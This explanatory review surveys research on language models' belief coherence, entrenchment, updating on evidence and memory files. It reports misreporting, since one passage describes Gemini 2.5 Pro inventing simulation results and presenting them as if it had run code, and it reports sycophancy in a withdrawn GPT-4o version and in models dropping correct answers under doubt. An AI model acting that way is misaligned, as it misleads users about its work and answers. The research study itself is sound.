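Written reasoning did better in other comparisons. For example, extended reasoning nearly eliminated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contradictions on reversed questions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had three open models play Twenty Questions about animals with reasoning on and off.

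They checked whether a model's probabilities for the animals matched what its own judgments about each clue implied. Suppose the candidates are an otter, a dog and a salmon, and the player has learned that the animal swims and has fur. A model might give "Does it swim?" a 0.95 chance of a yes for an otter, 0.6 for a dog and 1 for a salmon. For "Does it have fur?" it might give 1, 1 and 0. If the three animals were equally likely at the start, multiplying the two judgments for each animal gives 0.95, 0.6 and 0. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.39 and 0. A model that instead gives the otter a probability of 0.9 is inconsistent with its own judgments.

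Without reasoning, the models' probabilities were far from the implied ones after only a few questions. Reasoning greatly narrowed the gap for all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The same models also tried to identify made-up proteins from a text that gave all the relevant probabilities. With reasoning on, their answers were almost exactly right, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. The models typically kept rechecking the correct answer for thousands of tokens, much like the confirmatory reflections in mathematics.

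In a harder version, the calculation required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but without a tool for running code, it made up results and reported them as if it had run the simulation. When Filbry and colleagues gave it the tool, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

These results fit the theory that written steps let a model do longer calculations. In Twenty Questions, the model can see all the clues and combine them one at a time. Potash's models also did well when the text supplied every number. A model has less information to reason from when it must invent a number that fits one it invented in another conversation.

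### Related questions in one conversation

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether forecasts followed three rules. Different descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, and a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%.

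When the models answered the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of forecasts broke the rule in almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so writing out its reasoning did not prevent conflicts between conversations. The rates measure how often a bettor could guarantee a profit from the forecasts, not the size of that profit.

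Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of this inconsistency. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, like the pair of tickets on the new bridge. They gave fifteen models 60 days of returns for a stock and asked for the chances of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session.

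In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighboring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 for the combined range. A bettor could make a guaranteed profit of about 0.011 per dollar staked by buying one third of a ticket on each small range and selling one third of a ticket on the combined range.

The largest guaranteed profit also equals the distance between a model's forecasts and the nearest coherent set. If it is 0.002, the model could make all its forecasts coherent by moving each by at most 0.2 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 0.002, while Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199, roughly a hundred times as much. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

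Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B:

| Change to the questions | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one query | Fell almost to the level that rounding would cause |
| An event together with its opposite | Fell |
| Two events with little logical connection | Rose |
| Counts of past returns in each range | Fell |
| Instructions to count past returns, then use judgment | Rose |
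| A remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" | Rose |

Whether asking about two events at once helped therefore depended on how the events were related, as the conditional view predicts. The instructions to count gave the model a sensible written procedure but made its separate answers agree less, perhaps because its counts or later adjustments differed from one session to the next. Random variation was not the main cause of the original contradictions, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

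All fifteen models used their default reasoning settings, so the study can't show how coherent they would be without reasoning. The experiments with different questions also cover only one model and one kind of forecast.

### Why answers differ between conversations

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect a model's beliefs to conflict between conversations. Suppose half the people who wrote a model's training texts accept a claim and half reject it. Those who accept it use a formal style 70% of the time, and those who reject it 30%. A model that perfectly predicts these texts will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 0.3, sell it at 0.7 and gain 0.4 whether or not the claim is true.

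Both answers are accurate about the texts, because style is evidence of who wrote them. But a user's choice of style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. Training to predict text never compares the two answers, so more data or a larger model would not remove the conflict. The proof covers only this stage of training, and developers could add a comparison later.

In experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, Dragonevskiy found that answers to questions in the same format were already close to coherent. But a bettor could exploit contradictions between formats, or between a claim and its negation, for a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

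A model may also have no fixed belief behind its answers. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Their choice shifted from one turn to the next. A person could remember the choice, but the models had no written record of it to consult.

Consistency can be hard to separate from ability, since a model that gets everything right will also be consistent. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing multiple-choice questions for which any option could be correct, then checking whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the conversation grew longer. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent, while greater size alone did not. But the models with this training also made more logical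 errors, so the researchers warn that consistent beliefs and text that looks consistent don't necessarily occur together.

By contrast, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that, among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones followed the rules of probability better when they received new evidence. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

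### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's experiment with 16 requests per case also tests whether a model's separate answers agree. It covered nine models and three subjects, with 500 cases in each subject. The third subject was the results of social science experiments. Three of the requests were for a probability, given as a number, a range or a verbal rating, and the other 13 were for decisions.

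Their statistical model assigns each case one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. For each type of decision, it assumes that

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

where *b* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Together, *a* and *b* determine how high z has to be before the language model will usually act, and *b* determines how sharply its behavior changes around that point. If the instruction is to screen patients whose risk is at least 20%, the chance of screening should pass one half when z is 0.20.

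The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. The predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers for the most capable models, but were much worse for weak models. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

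Predictions for the strongest models also stayed accurate for a subject, or a way of describing the decision, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

This is good evidence that capable models' separate answers agree in an important way, but the test is easier to pass than the law of total probability. Because the main version fits *a* and *b* separately for each request, a model can do well even if it always requires better odds than its stated probability justifies. The test also covers only one claim at a time, so it can't detect a conflict between a model's beliefs about a news source and its beliefs about a textile plant. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities did not necessarily obey the law of total probability.

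Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated probability captures everything it uses in its decision. If it does, adding the decision to the stated probability should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. But adding it reduced prediction errors by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal effort and 5% for GPT-5 at high effort. The two GPT-5 results are too close to show a benefit from more reasoning.

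Studies disagree about how well models' stated beliefs predict their actions. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often didn't bet as their stated confidence implied, and in many cases bet in the opposite direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated beliefs matched their choices well. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or both.

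The prompts printed in Smolin and Wilder's paper tell the models to reason before answering, so their experiment can't show whether reasoning made the answers agree. Reasoning can also make answers disagree, since a model may produce different arguments in two conversations about the same case and so give different probabilities.

### Repairing contradictions with a solver

Software can bring a model's separate beliefs together and look for contradictions. In 2023, Nora Kassner and colleagues described a system called REFLEX that writes a model's beliefs out as a graph, a network of claims joined by logical links. It works in four steps:

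1. The model turns each possible answer into a claim and writes other claims that would support it, then does the same for those claims.
2. The software asks the model how strongly it believes each claim and each link between claims.
3. A solver, a program that searches for the best solution under a set of rules, labels every claim true or false so as to override as little of the model's confidence as possible.
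4. The system gives the answer that the repaired graph supports.

An earlier method, *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), used a tree of written explanations in a similar way. It measured the strength of a belief by asking the model about a claim and its negation, and calculating

(p − q) / (p + q),

where *p* is the probability of "true" for the claim and *q* is the probability of "true" for its negation.

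Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the claim that Captain Kirk is a character in *Star Trek* and 0.1 to its negation. The strength of that belief is the difference, 0.8. The model also gives 0.6 to the claim that he is part of *Star Wars* and 0.4 to its negation, for a strength of 0.2, and it accepts with a strength of 0.7 that a *Star Trek* character isn't part of *Star Wars*. These three beliefs can't all be true. The penalty for rejecting a belief equals its strength, so the solver rejects the claim about *Star Wars*, which has the lowest penalty.

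The repair is correct here because the model had higher confidence in the true claim. If it had had higher confidence in the claim about *Star Wars*, the same procedure would have removed the claim about *Star Trek*. A solver guarantees consistent labels for the claims in the graph, but its only evidence about which claims are true is the model's confidence. Kassner and colleagues reported that REFLEX made answers more consistent without making them less accurate. The graph also contains only the claims the model wrote down, so the solver can miss conflicts with the model's other beliefs.

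*LogicTrack* (2026) uses formal logic solvers to audit a model's chain of thought. In one check, a language model judges whether an assumption in a reasoning step conflicts with the facts given. Such checks can catch bad steps within a text, but a chain of thought that passes them may still contradict the model's answer in another conversation. For long scientific projects, Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of a model's beliefs and carrying it from one conversation to the next.

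Dragonevskiy tried to remove contradictions from the model itself. During training, a program looked for bets that would guarantee a profit against the model's answers, and the model was penalized for every profit the program found. This cut the profit available from contradictions between claims and their negations by a factor of about 100. But half of the training runs ended with answers that carried little information, since a model can avoid contradictions without learning anything about the claims. Adding a reward for probabilities that matched known answers fixed this problem in the small models. A model with 7 billion weights had almost no contradictions left, but it was also nearly certain of most of its answers, so overconfidence may explain part of its coherence.

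## Whether written reasoning moves beliefs toward the evidence

A model's beliefs may be coherent and still have little to do with the evidence. Researchers could test whether reasoning improves beliefs by comparing them with the right answers, but many questions have no known answer yet. For those questions, they can still check whether the model changes its mind in a biased way, using a rule about what a rational reasoner can foresee.

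### The martingale property

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to a new bridge opening this year, and an inspection report is due tomorrow. A good report would raise their belief to 0.9, and a bad one would lower it to 0.3. These numbers fit together only if the chance of a good report is two thirds, because

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

The belief is twice as likely to rise as to fall, but a fall would be twice as large, so the expected change is zero. If the person expected their belief to average 0.8 tomorrow, they would already have reason to raise it to 0.8 today. A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A rational reasoner's beliefs have this property, so the reasoner can't expect its next change of mind to raise or lower a belief on average.

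He and colleagues measure belief entrenchment with the Martingale Score, M, which is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in a belief from the belief before it (the prior):

M = [sum of (prior − average prior) × (change − average change)] / [sum of (prior − average prior)²].

Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and ends with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The numerator is (−0.3)(−0.1) + 0 + (0.3)(0.1) = 0.06, and the denominator is 0.09 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.18, so M is 0.33. A rational reasoner's score should be close to zero. A positive score indicates entrenchment, and a negative one means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise.

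### Scores for six models

He et al. tested models on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of events after the models' training data ended. Others came from a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either wrote a chain of thought or debated a copy of themselves that took the opposite side.

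The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model. They used no system prompt, one that told the model to be critical of its prior opinion, or one that told it to argue only for its existing belief. The table gives the scores for chain of thought without a system prompt:

| Model | Forecasting | Opinions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
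| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Each score covers one step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. If every step had a slope of 0.1, two beliefs that began 0.2 apart would be about 0.32 apart after five steps.

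With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The three negative scores are puzzling because they all came from paper review with the one-sided prompt, which told models to argue only for their existing belief and should have produced the most entrenchment. In forecasting, the prompts worked as intended, with an average score of 0.018 for the critical prompt, 0.031 for no prompt and 0.062 for the one-sided prompt. But the critical prompt barely changed the averages for opinions and paper review.

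Debate lowered the average score from 0.037 to −0.010 in forecasting and from 0.102 to 0.072 for opinions. He and colleagues conclude from a statistical analysis of all the results that debate reduces entrenchment. But in paper review, the average was 0.143 with debate and only 0.057 with chain of thought. (They report 0.086 for chain of thought, which matches their individual scores only if the negative ones count as positive.)

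DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others in the same analysis, and its belief changes were more likely to be toward the truth. This is encouraging for newer models, but results from one early reasoning model aren't enough to show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

### Entrenchment and forecasting errors

He and colleagues compared Martingale Scores with forecast accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Forecasts tended to be less accurate for combinations of model, prompt and method whose Martingale Scores were further from zero. For chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score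 of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25.

The models therefore knew little about these events. A forecaster with no useful knowledge gets a worse expected score by moving away from 0.5 in either direction. On a fair coin toss, for example, the expected Brier score is 0.26 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.29 for a forecast of 0.7. This general effect of overconfidence could explain some of the link between entrenchment and error. He and colleagues did not find the same link in paper review, perhaps because conference decisions are a noisy standard of truth.

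They also found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, except when the prompt told models to argue only for their existing belief. So a chain of thought can count as entrenched under this measure and still make beliefs slightly more accurate.

### What can distort the score

Sound reasoning can also produce a positive score. Suppose a model's information justifies beliefs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but its initial stated beliefs are a more cautious 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If sound reasoning then moves them to the justified values, M is again 0.33. These changes still break the martingale rule because they were predictable from the initial beliefs, but the reasoning corrected an error in those beliefs.

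The score in He and colleagues' experiment may partly reflect how a cautious reader responds to one-sided text, because GPT-4o, the model that judged the reasoning, gave its own probability after each step as an independent observer. Two people who did the same task on about 20 problems each gave similar probabilities, which correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to be an unusual reader, but the people may have been cautious too.

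Measurement errors can bias the score downward. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.5, but the judge reads it as 0.6 the first time and 0.5 the second. The belief seems to have started high and fallen. If the judge reads 0.4 the first time, the belief seems to have started low and risen. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* gives the slope that such errors produce, on average, for a perfectly rational reasoner:

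−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the errors).

If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. Such errors therefore can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and may have hidden some entrenchment. But the formula assumes that errors in successive readings are independent. GPT-4o filled in all the probabilities for a chain of thought in one response, so an error in one reading may have carried over to the next.

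### When new data arrive

The biochemical study, published in September 2026, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing laboratory experiments. In one task, a model had to find the combination of ingredients, concentration and temperature that made a chemical reaction work best. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a small batch of experiments and then received the results from a database. After each round, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated how strongly the model believed that each option, such as a particular temperature, belonged to the best combination.

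To correct for measurement errors, the researchers used the reading from the round before the prior. They divided that reading's covariance with the change in belief by its covariance with the prior. The error in the older reading affects neither the prior nor the change, so it doesn't bias the result. They tested this on a simulated, perfectly rational reasoner with noisy readings. The ordinary score was −0.035, a false sign of irrationality, while the corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

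The language models' corrected scores were negative, so there was no sign of entrenchment. The models overreacted to new results. Their beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones, as if the first few results had replaced most of what they believed before. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels, and when they disguised the task so that it didn't mention chemistry.

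Another test produced the same result. For a rational reasoner, the average squared movement of beliefs must equal the average reduction in uncertainty, where uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In the bridge example, uncertainty starts at 0.42. It falls to 0.18 after a good report and stays at 0.42 after a bad one, an average reduction of 0.16 when weighted by the probability of each report. The squared movement, summed over the probabilities of opening and not opening, is 0.08 after a good report and 0.32 after a bad one, and its weighted average is also 0.16. The language models' beliefs moved more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified, even after a correction for measurement errors.

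These findings may be compatible with He and colleagues'. Most of the belief changes in their study occurred while the models were reasoning without new information, whereas the biochemical study measured changes after new results arrived. A model could become more confident in its existing opinion when it has only its own text, and still overreact to a few noisy measurements. But the studies also used different models, and nobody has yet tested the same models in both situations with the same corrected measure.

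Other behavior in the biochemical study suggests that models are influenced too much by whatever is in their input. The models mentioned exploring new possibilities in their reasoning 92% of the time, but they proposed experiments similar to those already listed in the prompt. Two of the models chose more informative experiments when the researchers removed the list and let them learn from the results only through a statistical tool.

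### Answering the same question repeatedly

A model's beliefs can also change when only its own answers are added to its input. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instructed two small open models to answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, writing one letter per line. The models wrote no reasoning, and the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each letter at every point. By the martingale property, the average probability of an option should be the same for the tenth answer as for the first.

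In an example with Llama 3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of past answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty, because the letters vary more when the model doesn't clearly favor one.

They describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but those probabilities were much less accurate than its direct answers:

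| Method (Llama 3.1-8B) | General knowledge | School science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Many answers in a row | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Many answers in a row, starting from five independent ones | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |

Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently reduced the drift and restored the accuracy. This suggests that the model's own early answers had made its later ones worse, although the unusual instructions may also have contributed. A model's belief can therefore settle at a less accurate value than it started with. Kim and colleagues also trained the models to give stable probabilities from the first answer, and found that greater stability did not consistently improve calibration.

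### The top answer and the alternatives

On some questions, the evidence leaves several answers plausible, and a good reasoner should give each of them some probability. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether language models do this, using short texts that were each interpreted by 100 people. In one set, people judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and they often disagreed. The researchers compared the models' probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer.

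After writing a chain of thought, seven open reasoning models usually gave answers probabilities closer to the shares of people who chose them. The models didn't always choose the most popular answer more often, however. On one set, a Qwen model chose it 64.4% of the time, down from 68.8%, even though its probabilities came closer to the human shares overall.

Chen and colleagues gave each model chains of thought written by the others, to separate the effect of the text from that of the model. On the same set, the choice of text accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, so models that read the same chain nearly always did equally well. But most of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the human shares, and in how well the models ranked the answers, depended on which model was reading. The text accounted for only 8.7% and 13.1% of it, respectively.

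The text influenced accuracy mostly late in the chain. When models read only the first half of a chain, the choice of text accounted for 4% of the variation in accuracy. That share rose to 65% when they read nine tenths of the chain and 99.5% when they read all of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that models were following the conclusion at the end of the chain, the kind of copying that Garcia found in solutions to mathematics problems.

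Long reasoning can therefore determine which answer a model ranks first while doing little to determine the probabilities it gives the others. Reading almost any chain brought those probabilities somewhat closer to people's, but which chain the model read made little difference.

### Giving way to a user's doubts

A user's doubt can be a good reason to change an answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and its user questions 80% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones. If the user questions this answer, the probability that it is right falls to

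(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. However, if the user questions every answer, the doubt gives no information about whether this one is correct, so its probability should stay at 0.9. Researchers create this situation when they challenge every answer in an experiment, although nothing in the model's input shows this.

A model that abandons a right answer just because someone doubts it gives that doubt too much weight. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In 2025, He and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew because of its sycophancy. With chain of thought, its Martingale Score was 0.016 in forecasting and 0.070 for opinions. A version from about a week later scored 0.002 and 0.067, although the prompts were somewhat different. The sycophantic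 version thus looked nearly normal on this measure, probably because the test had no user to please. A low score therefore can't show that a model will keep a right answer under pressure.

Zhang's 2026 experiment showed the cost of pressure more directly, since pushing models harder to reconsider did more harm than good.

*Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026) tested how four models responded to conflicting evidence about 12 health claims, some well established and others uncertain or false. The experiment varied the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. Some models changed their positions much more readily than others, but none moved much on clearly false claims. Models may therefore change position mainly on claims they are uncertain about, which would be sensible if they responded more to good evidence than to an authoritative source. Twelve claims are too few to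 show how general this pattern is.

### Writing an essay for one side

A model's stated attitude can also change after it writes in favor of one side, even if nobody argues with it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral essay about statistics. They then asked it to set the essay aside and answer four questions about its "true perceptions" of Putin. Across 50 essays of each kind, its average rating of Putin was about one standard deviation higher after a favorable essay than after a neutral one, and about one standard deviation lower after a critical essay.

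In a second experiment with 900 essays, some prompts simply ordered GPT-4o to write for one side. Others told it that it could choose freely, but that an essay for one particular side would be more useful. The table gives its average ratings of Putin in standard deviations from the overall average:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Neutral | −0.10 | +0.01 |
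| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two sides was about a third larger when the prompt offered a choice. Lehr and colleagues compare this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. According to the theory, someone who freely argues against their own view can't explain it by saying they were told to, so they reduce the discomfort by changing their view. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human self, though they leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

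A simpler explanation for most of the change is that the essay was still part of the model's input when it answered the questions, and text that praises someone makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain the change when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay, but argue that it doesn't predict a larger change when the model had a choice. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it could choose, they had Claude 3.5 rate them. Differences in quality and tone did not account for the larger change.

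Jamie Cummins and colleagues disagree in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*.

Cummins and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings followed the slant of an essay whether or not GPT-4o had written it, and they point out that small, seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. Offering the model a choice also changed the wording of the prompt. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data refute this criticism and that they never claimed GPT-4o was sentient.

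The change is hard to justify on either account. The experimenters picked the side, so anyone who knew their choice could have predicted the direction of the change before GPT-4o wrote anything. A rational reasoner's beliefs don't move so predictably. Arguments that a writer collects for one side on request are weak evidence for that side, because the writer wasn't looking for arguments for the other.

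### The same experiment with people

Lehr and colleagues note that the effects in GPT-4o were far larger than those in people. The comparison is misleading because they divided the change by the variation among one model's repeated answers, while studies of people divide it by the variation among individuals. The human findings they relied on have also become less certain.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a classic experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants, 3,822 of whom were included in the main analysis. Most of the students had five minutes to write either arguments for raising tuition fees, which students generally oppose, or about a neutral topic. Among those who argued for the increase, some were simply told to write, while others were told that writing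 was completely up to them and signed a consent form.

Students who argued for higher fees became less opposed to them than students who wrote about the neutral topic. But those who were given a choice changed no more than those who were told what to write. The original 1983 experiment, which had only ten people in each group, had found a very large effect of choice.

Other psychologists objected that the students who received an instruction still felt fairly free to refuse. On a scale from 1 to 9, their average rating was 4.4, compared with 6.5 for students who had a choice. If both groups felt free, both might have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that in nine earlier studies the group without a choice had felt even freer, and researchers had still counted those studies as support for the theory. Another reanalysis found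 that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues warn that feeling freer may not have caused the change, since students with strong opinions might both feel less free and be less likely to change their attitudes.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that the effect of the essay itself gives dissonance theory some support. But the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of new arguments, which would work equally well whether or not they had chosen to write the essay. Cummins and colleagues prefer a similar explanation for GPT-4o, in which one-sided text changes the model's attitude regardless of who chose to write it.

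GPT-4o's stronger response to being given a choice therefore fits the textbook theory better than the students' behavior did. It might have learned the pattern from the many descriptions of dissonance experiments in its training data, though this is speculation.

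## Whether a revision lasts beyond the text it was made in

A person who changes their mind while writing usually keeps the new belief afterward. In the experiments on the Socratic effect, people's beliefs were more consistent a week after they first stated them. Writing doesn't change a language model's weights. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.4, finds a mistake in its reasoning and raises the probability to 0.7. Its later answers in that conversation can build on the 0.7, but a new conversation starts without that text, so the model may answer 0.4 again.

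### How much of a belief comes from the text

This matters because the model's reasoning about a single case can vary a lot, so it may not find the same mistake every time. Smolin and Wilder measured this variation by asking for probabilities after different pieces of reasoning about the same case. They used 30 cases from each of three subjects, with five pieces of reasoning per case, and asked five times after each piece. This gave 750 answers per subject from each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The instructions did not ask the models to settle on a number while reasoning, and no answer could influence another.

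The researchers summarized the results with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in answers about one case that comes from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Suppose a model answers 0.2 and 0.4 after one piece, and 0.4 and 0.6 after another. The two averages, 0.3 and 0.5, are each 0.1 from the overall average of 0.4, and each answer is 0.1 from the average for its piece. Half of the squared variation is therefore between the pieces and half is within them, so the correlation is 0.5 (ignoring a correction for small samples). It would be 1 if the model always gave the same answer after the same reasoning, and 0 if the choice of reasoning made no difference.

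The actual correlations were typically around 0.5. This figure leaves out differences between patients, and a model may consider one patient low-risk and another high-risk regardless of the reasoning it writes. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of what a model believes about kidney disease comes from its latest reasoning.

In a follow-up, the models wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and answered all 16 types of request after each piece. A model's stated probabilities predicted its decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning. Probabilities given after different reasoning about the same case still predicted them to some extent. The weights therefore seem to encode a rough belief that the written reasoning adjusts, and the adjustment is lost in a new conversation.

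### Beliefs that shift as text accumulates

Within a conversation, accumulated text can change a model's answers a great deal. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task and then asked again. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a risky request, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure, or researched the topic online, before answering survey questions about politics. The table shows how often four of the models changed their stated position:

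| Model | After debate | After persuasion | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Grok 4 changed its position most often after reading, at 27.2%. The models' choices of action changed too, but these changes did not always match those in their stated positions. For example, GPT-5 chose a different action 40.6% of the time after a debate.

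Reading a text usually moved a model's political views toward those of the text. Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences closest to the survey topic, which should have weakened the effect if the model had been learning relevant facts, but they found no consistent reduction. The general slant of the text may therefore matter more than its arguments on the topic, much as GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the slant of an essay.

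Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models moved toward the truth. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately and did not test how long they lasted. The shifts should disappear in a new conversation, unless the software carries over some of the earlier text.

### Keeping revisions in a file

Developers can make a revision last by saving it as text for the model to read again. They often do this for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and reset the island but kept each agent's files. One file recorded events, and another contained general knowledge and techniques.

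The researchers then gave these agents tasks they had never practiced and compared them with 13 new agents whose files were empty. Both groups had the same weights, so any learning had to be in the files. When the task was to get objects onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the new ones 3.5. One experienced agent had noted that throwing a rock hard enough creates more building blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks didn't change.

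The files preserved mistakes in the same way. One agent had written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. The note was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers erased it. Two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any tower built by an agent with empty files.

Experience may not correct such a note, because an agent that believes placing doesn't work has little reason to try it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of self-reinforcing error the central risk of storing reflections. But agents sometimes test an old belief. One agent had recorded that it could not place the rock, but it later tried again at a greater height and succeeded.

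### When the stored lesson is wrong

Reflexion, which stores a model's notes on its failed attempts, depends on those notes being right. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old records of the method, mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 16 of the 50 simulated household tasks that had required at least one note, at least half of the later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes for those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the model had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the correct instructions were in its input at the start of every attempt.

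However, the notes were not the main reason for most of these failures. When Dixit and colleagues erased them before every attempt, the model solved two of the 16 tasks on its first try. With the notes, those two had taken seven and eight tries. It still failed the other 14 within ten tries. More specific feedback helped a little. When a program listed the actions that had failed, the model named the right object in 86% of its notes and solved three tasks. The new prompt also restated the task, which may explain much of the improvement in the notes. GPT-4o mini, a later model, always named the right object without this help but solved only two of the tasks.

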